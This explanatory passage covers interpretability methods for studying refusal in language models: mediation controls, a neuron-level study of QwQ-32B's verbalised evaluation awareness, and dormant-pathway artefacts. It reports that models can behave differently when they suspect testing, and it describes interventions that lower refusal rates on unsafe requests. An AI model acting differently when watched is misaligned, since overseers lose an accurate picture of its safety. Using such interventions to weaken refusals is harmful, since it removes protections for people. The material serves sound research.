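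The random control shows that holding an arbitrary component fixed doesn't block steering, but it is easy to pass because steering usually moves the activation very little along a random direction. Suppose steering moves a later activation by 20 in 4,096 dimensions. The movement along a random direction is typically about 20/√4,096, or 0.3. If the refusal component changes by 8, holding it fixed undoes a movement about 25 times as large. A stronger control would use a direction that is unrelated to refusal but along which steering also moves the activation by about 8.

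The 24 points may not be the refusal component's share of the effect, because components can interact. If the model complies only when both the refusal component and a second signal fall, holding either one fixed prevents the whole effect, so each would appear to account for all 30 points. If a fall in either is enough, holding one fixed prevents none of the effect, even though both contribute. A complementary test is to change only the refusal component in an unsteered model, by the amount that steering changes it. If refusals then fall by about 24 points, interactions are less of a concern.

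The 24-point difference is also subject to sampling error. With 100 independent requests in each condition, its 95% interval would run from about 12 to 36 points. Using the same requests in both conditions would usually narrow the interval.

In mediation studies of people, researchers often can't set the intermediate variable, so they have to assume that nothing else influences both that variable and the outcome. In a language model, they can set the refusal component directly, but they have to assume that the model can process the resulting activation normally, even though it combines that component from one run with the rest of the activation from another.

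### Evaluation awareness and refusal

Some models remark in their written reasoning that a request may be a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. In earlier studies, steering models towards awareness of being tested made them refuse more often. If awareness itself has this effect, tests may overstate how safe a model is in ordinary use. But the extra refusals could also occur because the steering vectors overlap with the refusal direction. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to control for this overlap in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*.

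The researchers changed the activations of individual neurons, rather than steering, in QwQ-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They compared each neuron's activation in sentences about being tested with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning, and used this comparison to select up to 30,000 of the model's 1.77 million MLP neurons. They then fixed each selected neuron at its average activation in the other sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons almost eliminated remarks about testing.

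Fixing 20,000 neurons also lowered the refusal rate on 440 potentially unsafe requests by 9.3 percentage points, from about 60%. The missing remarks weren't the main reason, since refusals also fell on requests where the model made no such remark with or without the intervention. On those requests, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when the same number of random neurons were fixed.

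To control for overlap, Feng and colleagues calculated how the fixed neurons changed each layer's output and removed the part of that change along the layer's refusal direction. They then compared this version with the plain intervention and the unchanged model to divide the 9.3-point fall into three parts.

| Source of the fall in refusals | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that had contained a remark about testing | 5% | −2% to 11% |
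| What the neurons write along the refusal direction | 48% | 31% to 64% |
| Unspoken awareness and other internal changes | 47% | 32% to 63% |

About half of the fall therefore depends on what these neurons add along the refusal direction. However, the method preserves only their direct contribution. Attention heads and other neurons can still change the refusal component in later layers in response to the intervention, and the last row includes any effect of those changes. So the test is closer to removing the overlap from a steering vector at every layer than to holding the whole refusal component fixed. Preserving a different direction instead, one the neurons write along just as strongly, would show whether the 48% is specific to refusal.

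Feng and colleagues conclude that the same neurons support both evaluation awareness and refusal, which is true of the group but may not be true of individual neurons. On a second set of harmful tasks, fixing only 1,000 neurons made remarks about testing much rarer but left refusals near their original level. Refusals fell as the researchers fixed more neurons. Only 111 of the 30,000 neurons wrote strongly along the refusal direction, though this was about four times as many as in random groups. Some neurons may therefore affect mainly awareness and others mainly refusal. Fixing these subsets separately would help test this.

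The experiment does show that the effects of steering were hard to interpret because the steering vector changed refusals substantially but had little effect on the awareness that the model expressed. On the second set of tasks, steering against evaluation awareness lowered refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%, but remarks about testing only from 14.0% to 11.0%. Fixing 10,000 neurons gave a similar refusal rate, 22.3%, but cut the remarks to 1.5%.

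### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $u$ and $w$. The coordinate $u$ is 1 for dangerous requests and −1 for harmless ones, but later layers ignore it. The coordinate $w$ can make the model refuse, but it is 0 on all ordinary inputs. Ordinary refusals depend on a third component.

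A researcher who doesn't know this tests the direction $\hat p = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two coordinates. The test copies the component along $\hat p$ from a dangerous request, (1, 0), into a harmless one, (−1, 0). These components are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $\sqrt{2}\,\hat p$:

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

Now $w$ is 1 and the model refuses, as if $\hat p$ normally carried information about danger to the refusal mechanism. Copying $u$ or $w$ alone would have had no effect, because later layers don't use $u$ and $w$ is 0 in both activations. Copying the mixture works because $u$ differs between the requests and $w$ affects the output.

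The same arithmetic can produce a false result in a mediation test. Suppose steering changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and lowers refusals through the third component. If the researcher mistakes $\hat p$ for the refusal direction and holds it at its unsteered value, the activation becomes (0, 1). The dormant coordinate $w$ then restores the refusals, so the effect appears to have passed through $\hat p$ when it actually passed through the third component. Holding a random component fixed wouldn't reveal the mistake. Ablation can also mislead, because removing $\hat p$ from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which gives $w$ a value it never ordinarily takes.

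Difference-in-means directions are less prone to this problem. The average of $w$ is 0 for both kinds of request, so the difference between the averages is (2, 0), which has no $w$ component. Averaging does not protect directions trained for their effect on the output, such as G-W's code vectors and the refusal directions from Wollschläger and colleagues. Even with a difference-in-means direction, strong steering may push later neurons past thresholds that they rarely reach.

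Makelov and colleagues described the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) and reported examples in GPT-2 small. They proposed splitting a direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't. If the effect disappears when the second part is removed, the direction may work through a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this criterion would also reject some explanations that researchers have good reason to accept. They attributed the reported examples partly to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

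Researchers can also check a result by comparing the altered activations with ordinary ones. In the example, (0, 1) never occurs without an intervention, which is a reason to doubt the result. Feng and colleagues reduced the risk of unnatural activations by fixing neurons at their average values from the model's own reasoning. Each of those neurons then has a typical value, but the model may never produce thousands of those values at once.
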